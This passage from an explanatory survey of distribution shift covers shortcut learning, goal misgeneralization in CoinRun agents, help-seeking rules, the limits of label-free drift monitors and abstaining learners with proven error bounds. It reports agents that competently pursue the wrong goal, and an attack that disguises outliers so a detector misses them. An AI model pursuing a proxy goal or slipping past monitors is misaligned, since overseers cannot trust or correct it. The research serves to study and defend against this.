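Such differences could help an ensemble detect a broken shortcut, provided that some members use the cue and others use the true feature.

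### How much data would settle it

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, calculate how well training data can distinguish two explanations that nearly agree. Let two functions differ by ε, in root-mean-square terms, over the range of the training inputs. Each observation has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Given n observations, any procedure that guesses which function produced them must, for at least one of the two, be right with probability no higher than

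Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This covers familiar ways of choosing a model, such as comparing errors on held-out training data.

With ε = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, the limit is 60% for 100 observations and 99.4% for 10,000. Enough data can therefore reveal a small difference. But if the two functions are identical over the training range, ε is zero and the limit stays at 50%, which is chance, however many observations there are. Assuming that real data have structure does not remove this problem, because two smooth and plausible candidates are enough to cause it.

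The main illustration compares the sine function with a ninth-degree polynomial approximation. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A neural network trained on sine values between −π and π had an error of 0.3% in that range, but between π and 3π its error was 155.9% of the average size of the true values. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of only 0.3% between π and 3π.

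The second network succeeded because its inputs built in the assumption that the function repeats. If the true function had been the polynomial, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8%. The designer could have detected the problem within the training range only with enough precise data to find a gap of at most 0.007.

Data from just outside the training range can settle the question much faster. If the functions differ by 0.2 there and the noise is still 0.2, the best test needs 25 observations to reach 99.4% accuracy, compared with 10,000 inside the range. But designers have to know where to look and be able to collect data there.

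This result is about choosing the right answer for new inputs, which may be easy to detect. Any value above π is outside the training range, so a simple range check would flag it. On Waterbirds, the classifier can make mistakes without any such warning, because the training set already contains every combination of bird and background.

### An agent that runs past the coin

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an agent by trial and error, and shortcuts can affect what the agent learns to pursue. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so designers can train an agent on as many different ones as they want.

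Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin placed randomly. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running right and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards didn't favor learning one over the other.

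The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities after a shift but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They argue that it may be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can cause worse outcomes than one that gets stuck.

Success rates can understate the problem, because the coin is often in the agent's path. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the relocated coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference could be because the standard agent avoided obstacles better. When the standard agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

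Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, which estimates future reward while a separate component, the actor, chooses actions. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the presence of a coin made no significant difference. A detector based on those estimates would therefore be unlikely to react to a coin in the wrong place.

The actor and the critic had learned different shortcuts. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it in 114 cases and each time passed through and kept going, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

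Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Like the observations just beyond π, these levels separate two explanations that previously fitted equally well. The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game with cheese as the reward, agents kept using the cheese's usual location as a shortcut until it could appear across quite a large region.

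Changing what training optimizes can make better use of rare levels. Suppose an agent ignores the coin but always reaches the end, and gets a randomly placed coin by accident 55.5% of the time. If 2% of levels have random coins and each coin is worth 10 points, the agent averages 9.91 points, so correcting its behavior gains little under standard training. But on each level where it misses the coin, the agent loses all 10 points.

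*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead considers training that minimizes the largest expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable reward in a level. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not under this regret objective. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the minimax regret policy. The designer must still ensure that training can select levels in which the shortcut fails.

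### Asking for help before or after the mistake

An agent that can't be trained on every possible change could ask for help when something looks wrong. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of each level and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. At each time step in the new levels, the first agent could act alone or use the expert's action. They compared several rules for when to ask, using 1,000 levels.

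Five of the rules triggered a request for help when the agent was unsure which action to take, as measured by the probabilities or logits of its actions. With each of these rules, the agent collected more coins than it did alone. But most requests came after the agent had missed the coin and reached the wall at the far right, and the rules rarely triggered one when it came to the coin.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may have realized there was no coin at the wall. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended as soon as the agent reached the wall and took the coin, so even an agent that had learned only to run right was unfamiliar with being at the wall while the game continued. A coin halfway through the level, however, did not affect its choice of action.

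They then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map training observations close to a central point and flags new ones that land far from it. It did only slightly better on the raw image than the rules based on uncertainty, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels. A detector can therefore miss a change that is visible in its input. Deep SVDD did better on the agent's internal features, but its requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

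When all methods asked the expert for help equally often, asking at random did about as well as the better version of Deep SVDD and significantly better than the five uncertainty rules. Random requests are spread throughout a level, so some bring in the expert before the agent has passed the coin. Collecting the coin is therefore not evidence that a rule recognized the unfamiliar situation.

To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers trained two more on the new levels themselves, with access to the expert. This would usually be impossible in practice, because it requires knowing the shift in advance. Both did far better than every other method, but they used different evidence:

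| Information available to the rule | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

With the rule that used raw images, the agent asked the expert for help when the coin appeared, before it could run past the coin. The shift was therefore detectable from what the agent saw. With the rule that used internal features, the agent instead asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be and where the expert could help with the jump.

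Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This fits the critic's lack of response to the coin, but the evidence is indirect, because a rule based on ledges can succeed with little use of information about coins. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is present. Langosco and colleagues found that both the coin and the end wall influenced their critic's estimates to some extent, which suggests that the features may retain some information about the coin.

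*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for the methods in a larger comparison. It tested 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10. CoinRun was among the environments, but the shift there was in the difficulty of the levels, not the coin's position.

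Danesh and colleagues also trained rules with access to the test environment and the expert, and compared which information was most useful. In 15 of the 19 environments, rules given the raw observations did better than rules given only the agent's features or action probabilities. They conclude that an agent trained only to act alone may not acquire easily usable information about when it needs help.

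## Changes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

The relocated coin was visible in the agent's raw images, so a better rule could use it, but a pure concept shift leaves no trace in the inputs. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested how such a shift affects the indicators lenders can monitor before they learn whether borrowers repay.

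The data were 1.37 million loans made through the online lender Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple classifier on the 2008 loans to predict default, then compared each later year with 2008 using four indicators that need no labels. Two of them use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bins and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

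over the bins. One PSI covers the classifier's predicted probabilities and the other covers borrowers' features, such as income and credit score. The third indicator is the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. The fourth is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the classifier's confidence.

Solozobov then altered the later years in controlled ways, for example by flipping the recorded outcomes of some loans between default and repayment. The indicators for 2013 were:

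| Alteration to the 2013 loans | PSI, predictions | PSI, features | Entropy | KS, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| 25% of outcomes flipped | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise added to three features | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| The same noise, and 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |

Flipping loan outcomes alone changed no indicator in any of the ten years. This result was certain in advance because the indicators depend only on features and predictions, and Solozobov presents it as a check on the theory. If the flipped loans were a random quarter of the total, the flipping would have raised the 2013 default rate from 16% to 33%.

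In the unaltered loans, two of the four indicators already exceeded their alarm thresholds in 2009, and all four exceeded them from 2012 onwards. The default rate did rise, from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, but the indicators would have had the same values if it had stayed at 13%.

### Swapping every label

The two-world argument proves that no label-free monitor can detect a change that leaves the distribution of inputs the same. In the earlier example of swapped cat and dog labels, the photographs have the same distribution before and after the swap. The classifier's predictions, confidence and internal features are all computed from the photographs, so their distribution stays the same too. A label-free monitor is therefore as likely to raise an alarm before the swap as after it, even if the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%.

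The proof needs only an unchanged distribution of inputs, so it also covers partial changes. For any number a between 0 and 1, there could be a world in which the correct answer matches the classifier's answer with probability a on every photograph. All these worlds produce the same photographs, so without an assumption about how the answers can change, unlabelled data cannot rule out any level of accuracy.

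A few labels can be enough to detect a change this extreme. If a person labels two random photographs and raises an alarm only when the classifier got both wrong, the false alarm rate is 0.25% and the power is 90%. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% would take well over a hundred labels.

### Waiting for the answers

In many applications the labels eventually arrive without anyone collecting them. Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asked when a change is detectable in this situation. Solozobov gives delays of 30 to 180 days for card fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans.

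A detector that monitors errors cannot respond to a pure concept shift until labels from after the shift arrive. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) simulated a stream of 100,000 inputs with three abrupt changes. When labels came 10,000 inputs late, the alarms did too, and in the meantime the classifier's accuracy fell below 50% on a task with two equally common classes.

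*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) compares monitors of input features with monitors of precision on a classifier that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. Precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 as the simulated drift grew. A monitor of all 22 input features raised sporadic alarms both before and during the drift, and the alarms did not track the drift's size. Tests on the three most influential features found no significant change. A monitor of precision would have detected the drift if labels had arrived promptly, but with realistic delays of months to years it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

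Waiting for labels does not help when the system's own decisions determine which labels arrive. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose the share of rejected applicants who would repay rises from 50% to 90%, while nothing changes among accepted ones. The labels the lender receives have the same distribution as before, so the two-world argument applies even though the lender has labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists random audits as one way to obtain missing labels. For the lender, that would mean granting some loans that its classifier predicts will not be repaid.

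### Methods that claim to do without labels

Some researchers nevertheless claim that their methods can detect concept shift, often called concept drift, from unlabelled data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) presents one such method from American Express. It divides training data, reference data from the same period and new data into batches. It then measures the distance from a training batch to each reference batch and each new batch, and uses a t-test to check whether the average distance differs between the reference and new batches.

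Tan and colleagues define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution, but they state that without labels their test can detect only changes in P(x), whether or not P(y | x) also changes. The drifts in their simulations alter the mean, variance or correlations of the inputs and include no labels. The reported power therefore does not show whether the test can detect worsening predictions.

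Other methods compare something the model produces. *STUDD* (2021) calls its approach completely unsupervised and uses a student–teacher design, in which one model learns to imitate another. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares explanations of old and new predictions, meaning estimates of how much each feature contributed to them. Solozobov also describes monitors that use confidence, disagreement between classifiers, or a second model trained to predict the first one's errors. Each can indicate a change in P(y | x) only through some link with the inputs:

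| What the monitor uses | What has to be true for it to indicate a loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distance between old and new inputs | The correct answers change when the inputs change |
| Disagreement between models | New inputs on which the models diverge are also those on which they fail |
| Confidence | Confidence still matches accuracy after the shift |
| Explanations of predictions | Harmful shifts change which features drive the predictions |
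| Predicted errors | The classifier still fails on the same kinds of input as before |

None of these conditions holds when all the labels are swapped. A model that had learned to predict the classifier's errors would still predict an error rate of 5%.

Solozobov suggests that disagreement between models is the most promising indicator when an attacker changes the correct answers and preserves P(x). For fixed models this contradicts the proof, because their disagreement is a function of the inputs. Disagreement could reveal the change if the operator had retrained one model on recent labels, but then the information would come from the labels. It could also reveal a change in combinations of features that separate checks on each feature had missed, as with the cue and the true feature in the earlier model, but then P(x) would have changed.

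### Estimating accuracy

An operator may care more about the classifier's current accuracy than about whether the data have changed. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) offer a simple estimate of that accuracy, called Average Thresholded Confidence, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled validation images. The method finds the confidence level below which exactly 100 of the 1,000 images fall, say 0.62. If 230 of 1,000 new images fall below 0.62, the estimated error is 23%.

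These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on shifts that included distorted images, recollected data sets and new subpopulations. They depend on the same threshold still being correct after the shift. If the shift swaps all the labels, the confidence levels stay the same and so does the estimate.

Garg and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new P(x), an operator can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions determine the new P(y | x) uniquely. To see why with two classes, suppose two different versions of P(y = 1 | x) both fit everything known. A classifier that answers 1 wherever the first version is higher and 0 elsewhere is more accurate under the first version than under the second, so the operator cannot know its accuracy without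 knowing which version is true.

A clinic's rule of thumb makes the problem concrete. Normally 10% of patients have influenza. Of those, 80% cough, compared with 20% of the other patients, so 26% of all patients cough. The rule diagnoses influenza in everyone who coughs and is right for 80% of patients. One week, half of the patients cough, and the clinic has no test results yet. At least three explanations fit:

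| Explanation | Patients with influenza | Coughing patients with influenza | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An influenza epidemic | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Another clinic is sending over its coughing patients | 17% | 31% | 64% |
| Smoke is making people without influenza cough | 10% | 16% | 56% |

The epidemic is a label shift, like the influenza season in the earlier example. The referrals are a covariate shift, because a coughing patient is as likely to have influenza as before. The smoke changes how likely a coughing patient is to have influenza. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two bell curves, where a method that is right under covariate shift is wrong under label shift. Their claim that every classifier's error differs between the two assumptions is slightly too strong. If the classes are equally common in training and centred at −1 and 1, a classifier that splits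 them at zero has an error of 15.9% under both.

Theories of learning across distributions often describe the required link using the joint error λ, the smallest sum of training error and test error that a single classifier can achieve. If all labels are swapped at test time, λ is 1, and unlabelled data cannot reveal that either.

### When the change is recoverable

Label shift changes P(y | x), yet an operator who knows that nothing else has happened can work out the new P(y | x) from unlabelled data. If q is the new share of patients with influenza, the share who cough is

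0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.5,

so q = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 50%. The clinic can then calculate that 80% of its coughing patients have influenza. Under pure covariate shift the calculation is different. The rule is right for 31% of coughing patients and 97% of the rest, so with equal numbers of each it is right 64% of the time.

The label-shift calculation needs symptoms that distinguish the classes. With 1,000 patients, the share who cough has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Dividing by the 0.6 difference in cough rates between the classes gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the share with influenza. If only 25% of patients with influenza coughed, the difference would be 0.05 and the standard error about 26 points, too large for the estimate to be very useful.

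Unlabelled data can sometimes refute the assumption that only the frequency of the disease has changed. If only 15% of patients coughed, the equation would give a negative share of patients with influenza, which is impossible. But an estimate between 0% and 100% does not confirm the assumption. If smoke caused the coughing, the clinic would estimate that half its patients had influenza when the true figure was 10%.

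### How common concept shift is

How much these limits matter in practice depends on how often the correct answer for a given input changes in real data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets, in which each input is a row of recorded facts, such as a person's age and occupation. Changes in P(y | x) were the most common kind, whereas machine-learning research has concentrated on covariate shift.

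That finding covers only five data sets. It also does not imply that pure concept shifts are common, because P(x) can change at the same time as P(y | x). When both change, a label-free monitor might well raise an alarm, but the size of the change it measures would be a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes the prevalence of such shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. Photographs are less affected because people usually agree on what they show. Suppose a table records education but not fluency in the local language, and that among people with the same education, 60% of fluent speakers and 20% of others have a high income. In a region where 90% are fluent, 56% of these people have a high income. In a region where only 30% are fluent, 32% do. The best prediction therefore differs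 between the regions, even though the rows look the same.

Recording fluency would turn this concept shift into a covariate shift, which a monitor could detect from the inputs. An operator who suspects concept shift can therefore record the missing variable instead of collecting labels, if someone can identify that variable.

### Detectors that recalibrate themselves

Ordinary inputs also drift, which makes a detector's old threshold unreliable. Balachandran (2026) studied this in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using 96 combinations of network and data that covered images, text and documents. Thresholds set on training data for a false alarm rate of 10% produced a rate of 19.4% on new in-distribution data.

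Recalibrating on recent traffic is unreliable because the traffic can contain outliers. Without labels, one cannot tell whether normal data have drifted or outliers that resemble the tail of the normal data have arrived. Balachandran proves that this ambiguity limits every label-free method that sets a threshold on the score. In the theorem, α is the highest false alarm rate allowed for the detector, and π is the share of outliers in the stream.

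With 1,000 inputs, α = 0.05 and π = 0.1, the contaminated world has 900 ordinary inputs and 100 outliers. The old threshold is still right, so 5% of the ordinary inputs, or 45, score above it. All 100 outliers also score above it, and their scores have the same distribution as those of the 45. In the drifted world, all 1,000 inputs are ordinary, but ordinary inputs now score higher than before, and 145 of them are above the old threshold. The scores have the same distribution in both worlds.

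A detector that must respect the 5% limit in the drifted world can flag only 50 of those 145 inputs. Since it receives the same scores in the contaminated world, it flags 50 there as well. The outliers are spread evenly among the 145, so it catches on average 50/145 of them, or about 34%. In general, its power in the contaminated world is at most

κ = α / (π + α(1 − π)).

A detector that kept the old threshold would catch every outlier in the contaminated world, but its false alarm rate in the drifted world would be 14.5%. A few labels can help distinguish the two worlds, which more unlabelled traffic cannot do. In the contaminated world, 100 of the 145 high-scoring inputs are outliers, so a person who checked five of them at random would find at least one outlier 99.7% of the time.

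The ceiling applies to outliers whose scores resemble those in the normal tail. Outliers with more extreme scores are easier to catch, and a detector that uses the inputs themselves might catch outliers that can't be distinguished by score. The ceiling applies to that detector too if the outliers also look like ordinary inputs with high scores.

Balachandran's method, CDC, recalibrates while allowing for outliers. It estimates an upper limit on their share, using p-values that rank each new score among stored training scores. Half of the p-values of ordinary inputs should exceed 0.5, so if only 45% of all p-values do, about 10% of the inputs may be outliers. CDC adds a margin for chance to this estimate. If the limit is then 20% and α is 10%, CDC flags the top 8% of the stream. If the limit is correct, at least 80% of the inputs are ordinary, so CDC flags at most 10% of the ordinary inputs,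 even if every flagged input is ordinary.

The estimate can be too low if many outliers have p-values above 0.5. Balachandran acknowledges that nobody can rule this out without labels and offers a version in which the operator sets the maximum share of outliers in advance.

CDC kept the false alarm rate below 10% in all 1,695 test runs in which drift had noticeably raised it and at most 10% of inputs were outliers. The average was 4.2%. The last column of this table gives the median power of CDC, as a share of the power of a detector calibrated with true labels:

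| Share of outliers, π | Ceiling κ, α = 5% | Ceiling κ, α = 10% | CDC, α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 92% | 81% |
| 5% | 51% | 69% | 75% |
| 10% | 34% | 53% | 54% |

CDC can exceed the ceiling here because the test outliers were not the worst case. Balachandran points out that CDC's closeness to the ceiling is therefore not evidence that it is nearly optimal.

### Learning from its own alarms

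Some detectors store the most unusual inputs in a dictionary of supposed outliers, then flag new inputs that resemble the entries. If a detector adds a fixed share of every batch, it adds the most unusual ordinary inputs when a batch has no outliers. Similar ordinary inputs then look more like outliers, so the detector is more likely to add them too.

Let ρ be the share of the dictionary that consists of ordinary inputs. Balachandran found that the share of wrong additions was close to a + bρ, where a is the share of mistakes with a clean dictionary and b measures how strongly old mistakes cause new ones. When b is below 1, the dictionary settles where the two shares are equal, at

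ρ = a / (1 − b).

Over all the tests, a was 0.048 and b was 0.947, which gives a dictionary of about 91% ordinary inputs. The "self-poisoning" feedback matters much less when there are few outliers. When only 1% of inputs were outliers, a was 0.94 and b was 0.03, so nearly all additions would have been wrong even with a clean dictionary.

In streams where at most 10% of inputs were outliers and the outliers arrived in bursts, these detectors lost an average of 0.163 in AUROC compared with the same detectors without updates. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds gave a loss of 0.114. Detectors that instead stored apparently normal inputs lost much less, 0.026 and 0.028.

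Balachandran's remedy, WARDEN, compares each proposed addition with a fixed reserve of ordinary inputs, never with the dictionary itself. In the main tests, ordinary inputs made up at most 11.1% of its dictionary. But the clean dictionary did not improve detection, so an operator could do as well by not updating the dictionary at all. WARDEN also needs ordinary inputs that match current conditions, which the tests took from held-out evaluation data.

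In a simulated attack on WARDEN, the attacker made outliers resemble normal data by moving each one's features towards those of the nearest ordinary input in the reserve. After the features had moved three quarters of the way, WARDEN's power had fallen from 61.5% to 0.4%, although its average false alarm rate was 4.5%, within its 10% limit.

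## Learners that abstain with a proven error bound

The attacker who defeated WARDEN made outliers resemble ordinary inputs. Some learners have a proven error bound even when an attacker chooses every test input, as long as the correct answer to each input stays the same as in training. These learners abstain on some inputs, using the unlabelled test inputs to decide which.

### Rejecting single inputs

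Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call this PQ learning, where P is the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled ones from Q. It returns a classifier h and a selector, the part that decides which inputs get a prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two must satisfy

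(share of P that the selector rejects) + (share of Q that the selector accepts and h mislabels) ≤ ε.

The first term is a false alarm rate. The second counts only mistakes, so the selector may accept any number of OOD inputs that h labels correctly.

P and Q can be any distributions, but the definition assumes that a single rule f gives the correct label, 0 or 1, to every input in training and in use. It also assumes that f belongs to a known class of rules with a finite VC dimension.

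Their algorithm, Rejectron, searches for rules that fit the training data as well as h does but disagree with h on the test inputs:

1. Choose the rule h in the class that makes the fewest training errors.
2. Give every other rule c a score: the share of test inputs that are still accepted and on which c and h disagree, minus Λ times the share of training inputs on which they disagree. Find the rule with the highest score.
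3. If that score is at most ε, stop. Otherwise reject every input on which c and h disagree, and go back to step 2.

The weight Λ is larger than the number of training examples, so a single disagreement on a training example makes a rule's score negative.

Suppose a disease always puts a certain blood measurement inside some interval, and healthy people's measurements always fall outside it, but nobody knows the interval. Eight training patients, with measurements 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, are all healthy. Of 20 new patients, nine have measurements between 3 and 4, and four between 6 and 7. The other seven are alone in their gaps, such as the one between 1 and 2. Rejectron's h calls everyone healthy. With ε = 0.1, it runs for three rounds:

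| Round | Rule that disagrees most with h | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disease between 3 and 4 | 9/20 = 0.45 | Reject these nine patients |
| 2 | Disease between 6 and 7 | 4/20 = 0.20 | Reject these four |
| 3 | Disease in any one of the other gaps | 1/20 = 0.05 | Stop |

The true interval contains no training measurement, so it must lie within one gap. If Rejectron still accepts patients in that gap, h makes one mistake among the 20, which is within the limit of two.

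The general proof uses the same idea. The true rule f is always one of the candidates, and it agrees with h on every training example. Its score is therefore the share of test inputs that Rejectron accepts and h mislabels. Rejectron stops only when no score exceeds ε, so that share is at most ε. Rejectron never rejects a training example, so with enough training examples it will also reject few new inputs from P.

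The nine patients between 3 and 4 are suspicious only as a group, since each one is close to two healthy training patients. A selector that ignores the test data can't use this group pattern as evidence, so an attacker can find one mistake that the selector accepts and repeat it.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried this attack on classifiers of handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, they took one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with the brightness of one pixel changed very slightly. SelectiveNet, an abstaining network that learns only from training data, failed on these copies. A simple version of their approach, which trained a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, kept both false alarms and errors low.

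### Why this is possible when detecting novelty is not

The theorems of Fang and colleagues and the thin-slice example from Garov and Chaudhuri concern a learner that is given no OOD data and has to reject whatever is new. A PQ learner receives unlabelled test inputs, and in the thin-slice example these are enough to reveal the repeated OOD number.

The PQ learner also has an easier goal, because it does not need to find out whether a patient came from a new population. If the training patients at 4 and 6 had the disease, every interval that fits the data would contain 5. The learner could then diagnose a new patient at 5 correctly, even if that patient came from a population unlike any in training.

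Restricting the rules to a known class is also essential. If any labeling were possible, some rule would fit the training data but disagree with h on every new input, so the selector would have to reject every input not seen in training.

Letting a learner abstain changes what can be proved about how many examples it needs. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that without abstention, this number can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even with a small class of rules and strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. For Rejectron, which can abstain, the number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension, not on the number of possible inputs.

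The theory does not cover every kind of novelty. If a classifier can only answer "cat" or "dog", an airplane has no correct label, so it violates the assumption about f unless the designer changes the question, for example to "cat or not".

### What the guarantee costs

With n labelled and n unlabelled examples and a class of VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate is at most ε\* and the error at most 2ε\*, where

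ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With 100,000 examples of each kind, the theorem limits false alarms to 4.5% and errors to 8.9%, with 95% probability. With a million examples of each kind, the limits fall to 1.5% and 3.1%.

Without a shift, an ordinary learner's error falls faster, roughly in proportion to d/n instead of √(d/n), and provably no PQ learner can avoid this slowdown for every class. Suppose 100 rare kinds of input each make up 1 in 10,000 training inputs, but the test inputs consist entirely of these kinds, in equal shares. The correct label is 0 for every input, except that one of the 100 kinds may have label 1. A training set of 10,000 examples will miss about 37 of the kinds. If it contains no example labelled 1, the learner can reject the 37 missing kinds, which means falsely rejecting 0.37% of inputs from the training distribution,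 or accept them and risk errors on 1% of test inputs. Without a shift, accepting them would risk errors on only 0.01%.

The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on the share of test inputs the selector rejects. That share is at most the false alarm rate plus the total variation distance between P and Q, and this distance is 1 when their supports are disjoint. In the blood-test example, Rejectron rejects 13 of 20 patients, although at most nine of them could have the disease and perhaps none do.

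The error rate is the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of all test inputs, including rejected ones. If the selector accepts only 10% of test inputs and the error rate is 5%, half the predictions on accepted inputs are wrong.

Imperfect labels weaken the guarantee. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share η of both training and test data, no learner can guarantee that its error rate and false alarm rate will both be below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this limit is 5%.

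Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that rejections can affect some groups of people more than others. For example, a face classifier may do badly on dark-skinned people because its training photographs include few of them. In that case, the researchers recommend collecting more diverse photographs, or not using machine learning at all, rather than letting the classifier abstain.

### Rejecting the whole test set

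Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study learners that make a single decision about the entire test set. A TDS learner either rejects the test set or returns a classifier for all of it. Two conditions must hold with high probability:

- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier's error on the test distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

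This definition allows the learner to reject a harmless shift. For example, a hospital could go without its classifier for a whole day because of a new scanner that never caused a wrong diagnosis.

Testing whether the two input distributions are identical takes far too much data. For n yes-or-no features, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) cites a proof that checking whether all combinations are equally common takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features. Checking only for differences that some rule in a class of VC dimension d would reveal takes on the order of d/ε² samples. A TDS learner can ignore all other differences because they do not affect how often two rules in its class disagree.

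One method from Klivans and colleagues compares moments, which are averages of products of features. The cue and true feature from the earlier model show why products matter. If each is written as −1 or 1, both average 0 before and after the shift. But the average of their product falls from 0.9 to −0.9, because they agree in 95% of training cases and 5% of deployment cases.

The learner checks all moments up to some degree k and rejects if any has changed noticeably between training and test. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as its prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when enough moments match, two polynomials that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the test inputs. The proof requires every rule in the class to lie between two such polynomials, one above and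 one below, with a small average gap between them.

### The part of the error that input tests cannot measure

The guarantees so far assume that the correct answers stay the same and that some rule in the class always gives them. Without these assumptions, an extra term appears. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this form:

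test error of h ≤ training error of h + discrepancy + λ.

Here λ is again the joint error, the smallest sum of training and test error that a single rule in the class can reach. Discrepancy measures how much more h can disagree with another rule f on test inputs than on training inputs:

discrepancy = max over f of (share of test inputs on which h and f disagree − share of training inputs on which they disagree).

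Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) introduced this kind of distance in *Domain Adaptation*, and later work defined the version given here, in which h is fixed. An operator can estimate it from unlabeled inputs.

To prove the bound, let f\* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a test input, either f\* is wrong too or h and f\* disagree. So the test error of h is at most the test error of f\* plus their disagreement on test inputs. That disagreement is at most their disagreement on training inputs plus the discrepancy. h and f\* can disagree on a training input only if one of them is wrong, so their training disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. The training and test errors of f\* add up to λ, which gives the bound.

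Suppose a classifier h was perfect in training, and then all labels flip in a region that holds 10% of the inputs, while the input distribution stays the same. The discrepancy is zero, and tests of the inputs raise only their usual false alarms. Any rule is wrong on each input in the region either before or after the flip, so λ = 0.1. The bound therefore allows a test error of 10%, which is exactly the error h has. A TDS learner has to accept this test set, because completeness depends only on the inputs.

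Using a different classifier would not solve the problem. On the flipped region, a classifier's errors with and without the flip add up to 10% of all inputs. The learner receives the same data in both cases, so if it guarantees at most 1% error without the flip, it has at least 9% error with it. A selector could avoid those errors by rejecting the region, but its false alarm rate would then be 10%, and nothing in the data indicates which region to reject. If every label flips, λ is 1 and the bound permits any error.

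Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, notes that λ generally can't be estimated without test labels. λ can also be large under covariate shift. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under covariate shift, a learner without test labels needs both similar training and test input distributions and a rule that works well on both.

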